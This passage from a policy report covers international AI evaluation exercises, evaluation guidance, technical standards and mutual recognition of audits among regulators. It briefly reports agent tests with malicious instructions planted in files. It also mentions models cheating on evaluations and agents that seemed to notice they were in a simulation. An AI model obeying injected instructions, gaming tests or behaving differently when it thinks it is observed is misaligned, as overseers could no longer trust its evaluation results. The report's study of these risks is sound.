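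Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, in slightly different computing environments. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people at the participating institutes did the same.

Human raters, whose ratings took precedence, found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't reveal which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

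The automated judge disagreed with the human raters on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. If all the Japanese disagreements went the same way, an institute that relied on the judge would report a score almost 19 percentage points away from the human raters' score. The judge mostly went wrong when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. For example, when a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model gave practical advice with some cautions. The judge accepted the answer because of the cautions, but the human rater thought the detail encouraged the user.

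Some questions had no single right answer across countries. Canada's institute rated the Cantonese answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, several prompts no longer tested what their designers intended. One involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright in Canada expired in 2016. Two regulators who gave the same model the same prompt and got the same answer could therefore disagree about whether the model had helped someone break the law.

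Each language had only one scored run, and most had few human raters, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the models. The disagreements between raters are still useful evidence about the method.

### The third exercise, on agents

The same nine members took part in the third exercise, from July 2025, which tested agents. The US didn't take part, although its institute had written some of the software.

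*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers both parts of the exercise. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used two models and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but included a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read, or left out information the agent needed to act safely.

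The two models passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. In some tasks, an agent failed if it did something unsafe or if it couldn't use the tools properly. When tested in English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. A more skilful agent could therefore get a better safety score without being more careful.

Two other models acted as judges and disagreed with the human raters even more often than in the second exercise. The average disagreement rates were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Sometimes an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Human raters counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

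For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open models, labelled E and F, on 40 professional-level hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from InterCode. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then varied one setting at a time.

The choice of tasks had by far the largest effect. With the ordinary prompt, Model E solved 67.5% of the InterCode tasks but only 10.5% of the Cybench ones. Changing the prompt, removing one of the tools, or doubling the token limit had no significant effect.

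Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, reduced Model E's scores but not Model F's. UK AISI's summary swaps the two models, but the full report's statistical analysis and graphs both show the decline for Model E. The models also ran with different limits on which words they could choose, which may be why only one was affected.

The harness made a much larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, but the changes in the joint exercise were small. When the testers removed the tool for running Python, the agents could still run Python from the command line. They used far more tokens to do so (13 times as many for Model E and 120 times as many for Model F on InterCode), so a tight token limit could have lowered their scores. On ARC-AGI-3, the Standard harness took away the model's memory of its own reasoning, and the model had no easy way to make up for the loss.

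The number of attempts mattered too. Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others on 57% of the InterCode tasks, and Model E did so on 49%. Two institutes running the same test with one attempt per task could therefore get quite different scores. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten were probably more than necessary.

Some tasks were faulty. One gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A search of the transcripts found signs of problems with the test computer in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks another way, but two institutes with different computer set-ups could easily mistake such problems for a difference in capability.

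### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published a list of points that its members agree on and another of questions they haven't settled. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they develop or run it.
- They should explain their methods so that others can repeat the test.
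- They should adapt the settings to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited.
- They should report each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's performance.
- They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
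- They should state how uncertain the results are and design tests whose results also hold outside the laboratory.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

The five open questions are harder:

- Should every evaluation rest on a risk model, which explains how the thing it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when they are short of money, people or time?
- Which details should they publish, and which should they keep secret because they could help someone misuse AI?
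- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test whole AI systems rather than just models?

The eight points of consensus are sensible but very general. An evaluator could follow all of them and report either 62.7% or 99.9% for Astra, though a reader would at least know which harness produced the score.

### The guidance of July 2026

The Network's first detailed guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July, when the members met in Seoul. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models on behalf of governments and businesses. It covers only existing tests that software can score, often with a language model as the judge.

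The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the American center on automated benchmark tests, and repeatedly refers readers to it for details. Both documents use the same three design principles: make results comparable, test under realistic conditions and control costs. The Network adds more specific advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation. A member that follows the Network's guidance therefore already follows much of the American approach. This helps harmonisation because the US has no binding federal rules to align with.

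NAAIMES recommends scoring every model's output in the same way. The prompts and settings should be identical only if that suits the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's best performance should adapt them to each model, because a prompt that works badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. For Astra, that purpose would favour the Provider Adapter.

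An evaluator who adapts prompts risks overfitting, which means trying so many variations that one happens to suit the test questions. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. The evaluator looks at two to five questions to become familiar with the model, uses about 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompts and settings, and keeps 20–30% for the final score.

The split makes results fairer but less precise. If a benchmark has 200 questions and the evaluator keeps 25% for the final score, that score depends on 50 questions, and the margin of error for a model that gets half of them right is about 14 points either way. A benchmark with only 40 tasks, such as Cybench, would leave 8 to 12 for the final score. Choosing different questions for the final set would add another source of disagreement between two institutes, so they should ideally agree on the split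 in advance.

NAAIMES also wants evaluators to record the model's version, the company that serves it, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. They should keep full logs, use established testing software and check automated judges against human ratings. Companies may serve the same model with different context lengths or less precise parameters, so evaluators should investigate results that differ substantially from published ones. These records would have helped the three institutes find the errors in their GSM8K scores sooner.

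The guidance helps less with METR's problem. It suggests ways to prevent and detect cheating, such as cutting off internet access and scanning transcripts, but doesn't prescribe how to score cheating. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether a model has passed a legal threshold.

### Testing agents and whole systems

NAAIMES left three things out of this first guidance: tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Many of the recommendations also apply to agents, but evaluators of agents have more to standardise because they have to build an environment with files, tools and sometimes other computers, and every part of it can change the score.

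Institutes also have to judge the agent's trajectory, meaning everything it did and the reasons it gave, rather than only the outcome. An agent might try to send someone's password to a stranger and fail because the email tool is broken. An institute that looks only at the outcome will record no leak, while one that reads the trajectory will record an attempt. Seah and colleagues also found agents that seemed to realise they were in a simulation, which may have affected how they behaved. Realistic tools make this less likely, but the testers in the exercise used simulated tools to avoid causing real harm.

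UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Singaporean institute's post on how to test whole systems, written for the Seoul meeting. The post recommends starting from the relevant risks, building a realistic test environment, and combining fixed rules, automated judges and human raters to assess both the result and how the system reached it.

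A system's test result is valid only for the configuration tested. If the developer loosens a filter the next day, an institute that tests the new version may get a different score for the same model. Regulators who exchange such results would also have to tell each other when a developer changes the system. Tests of the model without its safeguards stay valid for longer, but they don't show how much protection the public has.

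Sharing enough detail to repeat a test can also be dangerous. Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency, except for sensitive material such as test data on biological weapons or methods that bypass safeguards. Yet these are the subjects on which regulators most need to compare results. Government institutes could exchange the sensitive parts confidentially, but outside researchers could not then check their work.

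The members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents. Until they agree on it, the shared advice will be least detailed for agent testing, where harnesses seem to matter most.

### Who gets to test

The Network's guidance isn't binding, even on its members. China isn't a member, although Chinese developers produce some of the most capable models. Other countries can still download and test Chinese open-weight models, but Chinese officials have no say in how the Network designs its tests and little reason to accept the results.

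The joint exercises mostly used open-weight models, so the institutes rarely depended on a developer's permission. But developers decide who can test their latest closed models before release, and on what terms. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. An institute with access only to the public version would probably have detected less cheating and might have measured weaker capabilities.

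OpenAI also had to approve METR's published account. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

A developer can also refuse access altogether, as Anthropic did when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute. The legal commentary on Mondaq describes this as the first such refusal for a major model. The institute could still test the public version, Fable 5.1, but that version's safeguards would probably hide many of the cyber and biological capabilities the institute most wants to measure.

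## Technical standards and codes of practice that several laws can share

The International Network's guidance on testing binds nobody, but a law could make it binding by referring to it. Legislators often leave technical detail to an outside document. A building code, for example, may require wiring to meet a named electrical standard, so legislators don't have to decide how thick each cable should be. If several countries' laws refer to the same document, their technical rules will match without a treaty.

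### Fixed and moving references

A fixed reference names one dated edition of a document, and later editions have no legal effect until someone updates the reference. A moving reference always points to the latest edition, so each revision changes what the law requires.

Suppose a standards body publishes a test of hacking skills in 2027, and three countries pass laws that cover any model scoring at least 50% on it. Laws A and B name the 2027 edition, while Law C refers to whichever edition is current. One model scores 40% because the 2027 edition uses a basic harness. In 2029 the body switches to a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between steps, and the same model scores 75%. Law C covers the model from then on, but Law B doesn't cover it until Country B updates its reference in 2031, and Law A never covers it because Country A doesn't update its reference.

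| Period | Law A (2027 edition) | Law B (updated in 2031) | Law C (current edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 40%, not covered | 40%, not covered | 40%, not covered |
| 2029–2030 | 40%, not covered | 40%, not covered | 75%, covered |
| From 2031 | 40%, not covered | 75%, covered | 75%, covered |

Developers in Country A have had stable rules, but regulators there still use a method that its authors have abandoned. Law C kept up with the technology, but a committee gave a developer new duties that no legislator or official in Country C had decided to impose. If all three countries had used moving references, their laws would have changed on the same day, even if the revision had been a mistake.

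Laws A and B stayed in agreement for two years after the revision, and came apart only when Country B caught up.

The 50% threshold stayed the same in all three laws. A legislature that sets the threshold in statute and leaves only the test method to a standards body still gives that body a good deal of control over which models the law covers. The committee could equally have made the tasks harder, and Law C would then have stopped covering some models.

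A moving reference updates a law only when the responsible body revises the document it refers to. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years, according to Fort (2024) in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, although a committee can start earlier. If the right compute threshold tripled each year, a threshold written into such a standard would be too low by a factor of 243 (3^5) after five years. ISO/IEC standards are therefore poorly suited to compute thresholds, but they could work well for terms and procedures that change slowly.

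### ISO/IEC standards

The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had 39 participating members and 26 observers in August 2024, when Fort counted 31 published standards and another 35 in development. Each participating country has an equal vote. The committee works only on proposals that its members make and approve, so it can't set its own agenda.

Most of the committee's early work covered terminology and AI in general rather than frontier models. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. An auditor can certify that a company has the procedures it requires, but the certificate doesn't show whether the company's latest model could help with a cyberattack, so two regulators could both require the standard and still disagree about the same model.

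A standard and a law can define the same word differently. ISO's general guidance on risk management defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which for a company can include the risk of losing money. The EU AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives very well while neglecting risks of harm to others. This difference is one reason European standards bodies are writing their own quality-management standard for the AI Act rather than adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

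ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so when a law refers to one, companies may have to pay to read what the law requires of them. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in March 2024, when it ruled, in a case mainly about toy safety, that the public interest in access to European harmonised standards outweighed the reasons for withholding them.

### European harmonised standards

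A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A company can ignore the standard, but then has to show in some other way that it complies. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the presumption is available for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models.

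Legally, this is a fixed reference that the Commission can update without a vote in Parliament. The Commission refers to a particular edition, and a new edition doesn't give the presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it. A public authority therefore checks each revision before it has legal effect. This answers much of the objection to moving references, but the checking takes time.

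The bigger problem has been getting the first editions written. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. No draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when one on quality management did. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies faced having to comply without the standards meant to show them how.

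The rules for high-risk AI systems are separate from those for frontier models. They apply to systems with particular uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, however much compute went into the underlying model. Even a small program that ranks CVs can be covered. A frontier model can have systemic risk even if nobody uses it for these purposes.

The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus. Another reason was that some member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules. Under the proposal of November 2025, the rules would have started to apply some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by a final date at the latest. This would have given private committees a large influence on when an EU law took effect.

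The final version dropped this link and set fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. If the standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver. That would be quicker, but the specifications would be purely European, and other countries would have less reason to use them than a standard their own experts had helped write.

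The postponement didn't apply to the duties for general-purpose models. Developers of these models don't appear to have a harmonised standard to follow yet either, but they have a code of practice.

### The EU's code of practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from developers, academics and civil society, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

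A developer that signs the safety and security chapter commits to writing a framework that explains how it will manage systemic risks. For each model, it then identifies the risks, evaluates the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must consider at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model.

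The chapter calls for evaluations that are at least "state of the art", without listing the tests. This requirement refers to good practice as it changes, instead of to a document, so the code does not go out of date as soon as a benchmark does. However, the AI Office and a developer can disagree about what the state of the art is. The Network's guidance could help settle some of these disagreements.

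Signing the code has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act let developers rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but only following the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

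Article 56 of the EU AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating reviews of the code of practice, particularly as new standards emerge. The Act sets no interval for reviews, and no legislature has to approve a new version. This should make the code the easiest of the EU's documents to keep current. But the code is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes a revision can reject it and argue that its own methods are adequate.

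### California's duty to explain

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standards or editions, and it doesn't require developers to follow any particular standard. A developer could probably comply by explaining which standards it considered and why it rejected most of them.

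SB 53 strengthens this duty by also requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework says it evaluates its models according to the EU code's safety and security chapter, and the developer then skips those evaluations, California's Attorney General could in principle seek a penalty. The EU code would then have legal force in California even though no Californian legislator had voted on it. Developers may write vaguer frameworks to avoid this risk.

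Developers use a single document for both California's SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with both (OpenAI, 2026). Using one document is easier because SB 53 and the code both ask for a risk framework and expect developers to review it at least once a year.

Standards often don't specify what an assessor should check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards and other frameworks into open specifications with practical assessment criteria. Evidence from assessments should then be reusable when different companies supply the model, the hardware and the application. Government institutions might also trust each other's assessments more easily if they used the same criteria.

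Australia may go further than California. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans to legislate duties for frontier AI companies through its own AI Standards. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce the duties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise as global standards evolve.

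The Australian proposal sounds, at least in part, like a moving reference. But the government hasn't published draft legislation, so it isn't clear whether a new international standard would change Australian duties automatically or only after an official adopted it. The government also hasn't published a threshold for which companies are covered.

### Bringing AI safety institutes into standard-setting

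Government institutes such as AISI test frontier models themselves, while most members of the ISO/IEC committee are general standards organisations that have to ask others for advice on AI. Fort compares three ways of using the institutes' expertise, judging each by how quickly it could respond to change, how widely countries would accept the results, and how much technical knowledge the participants would have.

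| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the UK and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The ISO/IEC committee, with institutes advising their national bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

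Fort wants the three to run in parallel. For example, a small group of institutes could draft a standard quickly and later submit it to the ISO/IEC committee for wider approval.

These ratings matter more when a law uses a moving reference, because the body behind the document then effectively writes part of the law and needs a lot of legitimacy. With a fixed reference, legislators or officials can read the text before adopting it, so a small expert group with little legitimacy of its own is easier to accept.

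The first model has come closest to happening. The International Network has nearly the same members as Fort's list, but with Kenya and without Germany and Italy. Fort gave safety thresholds as an example of what this group could do well, but the network has produced guidance on evaluation instead. It published its first detailed guidance 20 months after its founding, which is much faster than a five-year revision cycle, but developers changed their models and harnesses many times during those months.

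Fort also warned that most institutes would need broader mandates and more staff to set standards. The American institute already had a mandate for standards, but it has since been renamed twice and no longer has "safety" in its name. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and Arvind Raman was named as his successor (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*). This much turnover will make it hard for the institute to lead work that takes years.

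The second model has made less visible progress. In November 2026, Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, agreeing to develop and follow common technical standards. Neither the American nor the Chinese government had signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

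### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers have also tried to set standards themselves. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. The forum would use its members' technical expertise to advance evaluations and benchmarks and support industry standards, according to the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body with more power. The federal government would oversee it, industry would provide most of its money, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. At first, developers would voluntarily share models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them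 before its developer could release it in the US.

The body would choose benchmarks and classify a model as "Frontier-class" if it scored above certain thresholds. It would update the benchmarks as capabilities improved. At first it might also revise its safety evaluations every quarter, a rate of 20 revisions in the five years that an ISO/IEC standard typically lasts. If Congress made the tests compulsory on these terms, it would be using a moving reference, and the body would decide both which models the law covered and which tests they had to pass.

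Hassabis based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates the American brokerage firms that fund it. He hoped to have the new body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The White House was soon reviewing a similar proposal, but the plan for federal oversight stalled.

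OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for such coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

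Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources in the same outlet's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed the report but could not verify it. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, so the authority is best treated as a plan.

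*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report by 李, lists more of the authority's planned functions. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the center at NIST. The authority would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be left out at first, but could be covered if their models became capable enough.

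Auditor accreditation could matter soon. Six companies that signed a White House accord on AI, including the three behind the authority, agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Because the standards are internal, two companies could pass their audits while meeting different requirements.

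### Expertise and industry control

Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, such as the two settings that tripled OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3. They also have far more money for large tests than the center at NIST has. Without their help, a standards body would probably write tests that are easy to misapply or already out of date.

Companies might use the body to protect themselves, by keeping the tests lenient where their own models do badly or by adding requirements that a large company can easily afford and a new competitor can't. An annual audit costing $5 million would hardly affect Google but could stop a start-up from releasing a model. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules. Wright reports that he warned of "moat digging".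 CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reports that Cohere, a smaller developer, raised the prospect of a cartel and that Senator Bernie Sanders opposed relying on voluntary industry standards.

The comparison with FINRA partly addresses this worry, but only for the version Hassabis proposed. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, and must approve most of its rule changes. The authority the three companies are planning would also be funded by industry, but it would have no supervisor.

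A standards body controlled by the regulated companies could still be useful if governments treated its standards as proposals. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI itself wants compulsory national rules based on capabilities, and the body could propose the test method such a law would need. If the law used a fixed reference, a public institute could check each edition before it took effect, and competitors and outside researchers could object. Developers would contribute what they know without deciding alone which companies the law covers. A moving reference to the body's standards would be much harder to defend, even if its tests were the best available.

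## When one regulator accepts another's assessment

Two regulators can refer to the same standard and still each insist on checking a model themselves. A developer that sells in five jurisdictions may then have to prove the same thing five times. Regulators can avoid this by accepting each other's work. How closely their rules need to match depends on which parts of that work they accept.

Suppose an American laboratory tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks, and the model completes 55. An auditor reviews this result along with the developer's safeguards, and reports that the developer manages the risk adequately. The American regulator then finds that the developer has complied with the law. A European regulator could accept the test data, the auditor's report or the finding of compliance.

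To use the test data, the European regulator needs to know exactly which version of the model the laboratory tested and how it ran the test, since the harness alone can change a score a great deal. But the two regulators don't have to agree on which scores count as dangerous. If American law treats a model as dangerous once it completes 60 tasks and European law sets the threshold at 50, the European regulator can use the same score of 55 and classify the model as dangerous under its own law.

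An auditor's report already contains a judgement, which the European regulator can rely on only if the auditor answered a question that the regulator must also answer under European law, was independent of the developer and saw enough evidence. If the auditor used the American threshold of 60 and left out the score, the European regulator might never learn that the model had passed 50.

A regulator that accepts compliance with another regulator's law doesn't examine the model itself. The two laws can use different words and procedures, but they have to cover the same models and protect the public about equally well. The American regulator also has to enforce its law.

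| What the regulator accepts | What has to match | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | The model version, with a full record of the test method | Thresholds, duties and definitions of a frontier model |
| An auditor's report | The question the auditor answered, and the rules on independence and access | Penalties, legal form and who licenses auditors |
| Compliance with the other law | The models covered, the level of protection and the quality of enforcement | Wording and procedure |

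### Test data in a common format

*The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a way for regulators elsewhere to reuse the documents that developers write for the EU. Under the EU's code of practice, providers of models with systemic risk prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. Christoph proposes adding an evaluation summary in a fixed format. It would state the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards covered.

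A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then use the summary to decide whether the evaluation meets its own threshold. If the AI Office instead accepts reports in any format, Christoph expects every jurisdiction to design its own template, so a developer could end up preparing five packages.

Only the reporting would be standardised, so evaluators could keep using different methods. Christoph values this because one method may reveal a risk that another misses. He also sees an advantage for the EU, because if one European file costs less than a separate file for each country, developers will use it even in countries that have not adopted European rules.

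He expects this to work best in countries that import AI. Countries that want their own AI industry may prefer to build up domestic evaluators, even at a higher cost. For frontier AI this is a large exception, because it probably includes the United States, whose center at NIST has a mandate to guard American developers against burdensome foreign rules.

A common format doesn't help if regulators distrust the evaluator. Christoph therefore wants the Commission to endorse minimum conditions for outside evaluators. He would build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers independence, access and transparency. He also proposes an accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so a slower process could leave developers waiting for an evaluator.

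The UK and Canada took a smaller step in October 2026, when they renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security, according to the text in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. They plan to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake" of appropriate security practices, share evaluation methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Neither government promises to accept the other's results, and the UK has no statutory requirement that a Canadian test could satisfy. The partnership could still spare the two institutes some duplicate work. It also provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes both countries. This could help with tests of biological or cyber capabilities, whose details would be dangerous to publish.

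### Auditors and verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create two kinds of outside review. Under the July 2026 House text, every large frontier developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its own risk framework. A very large developer would also need a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A developer that followed a framework that was too weak could pass the audit but should fail the IVO's assessment.

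A foreign regulator would therefore learn more from the IVO's report, although the IVO still answers a different question from the EU. The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or evading control.

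The EU's code also requires developers to consider harmful manipulation. A model that helped someone mislead millions of voters might not injure anyone or damage property, so an IVO could leave manipulation out of its assessment. The AI Office could accept the American report on weapons and cyberattacks but would need a separate assessment of manipulation.

The bill's licensing rules are meant to keep the IVOs' methods up to date. An applicant would have to explain how its benchmarks will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. An IVO would report at least every six months, and would have seven days to file a supplementary report if a new capability or a change to the model invalidated an earlier finding.

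The bill would require developers to publish the regular reports, with redactions, but not the supplementary ones. A European regulator could therefore keep relying on a published finding after the IVO had withdrawn it, unless the developer or the US government told the regulator about the withdrawal.

The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This may persuade more organisations to take on the work, but it removes one reason to be careful. Other regulators would depend heavily on the Under Secretary to withdraw bad licences.

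Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, already requires an audit. A developer could use one audit for both Illinois and the federal government if both required it to cover the same framework and period, and the auditor met both sets of independence rules. The federal bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. An auditor that met only a looser state rule could not do the federal audit.

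The White House accord of September 2026 offers a weaker basis for acceptance. It is voluntary, and the companies' deadline for hiring external auditors falls a month before their deadline for internal standards, so an auditor could start work before the standards are finished. Since each company writes its own standards, a regulator could use such an audit only for facts about that company's controls.

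### California's clause on federal incident rules

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, lets the state treat compliance with federal rules as compliance with its own, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. Under the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require reports to California.

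A developer that wants to follow the federal document declares this to the office. It then counts as complying with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standards. If it fails to meet them, it violates California law.

The statute lets any frontier developer use the clause, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a safe harbor for larger developers. Foreign rules don't qualify, so a report to the EU AI Office can't replace a report to California.

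The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would probably qualify. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. They would also have to report the theft of a model's parameters even if nobody is hurt, whereas California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury.

California can designate federal guidance documents, even though federal guidance doesn't bind anyone by itself. Once a developer has declared that it will follow a designated document, ignoring that document violates state law.

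If the federal document no longer meets the conditions, the office must revoke the designation. The statute sets no deadline for revoking it and provides no transition period afterwards. Suppose a designated federal rule requires reports within 72 hours, and a new administration extends the limit to 30 days on 1 March. California agencies normally have to allow at least 45 days for public comment before they repeal a regulation, so the office might not revoke the designation until 1 July. A developer that discovered an incident on 1 April could wait until 1 May to report it, although California's own rule allows only 15 days. The 15-day limit would apply again on 1 July, with no grace period.

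This example assumes that the designation follows the federal rule as it changes. If the designation names a dated version of the rule, the developer would have to keep reporting within 72 hours to stay protected in California, whatever the new federal deadline is. The statute doesn't settle whether later changes carry over, but the office could do so in its regulation.

California can also end the equivalence by changing its own law. If the legislature cut the state deadline to 24 hours, an unchanged federal rule of 72 hours would probably stop being substantially equivalent, and the office would then have to revoke the designation.

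### Federal limits on state law

Congress can also make states accept federal rules in place of their own. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would do this for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A developer that complied with federal law would have to show little more to California, New York or Illinois on these subjects, even if those states thought the federal protection too weak. States could still set conditions, such as a stricter audit, when they buy AI for their own use.

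On 19 November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption". The bill would override state laws that protect the public less than it does and leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The article noted on 29 November that the full text was still unpublished. Each state would keep at least the level of protection its own law provides, but developers could again face several sets of rules.

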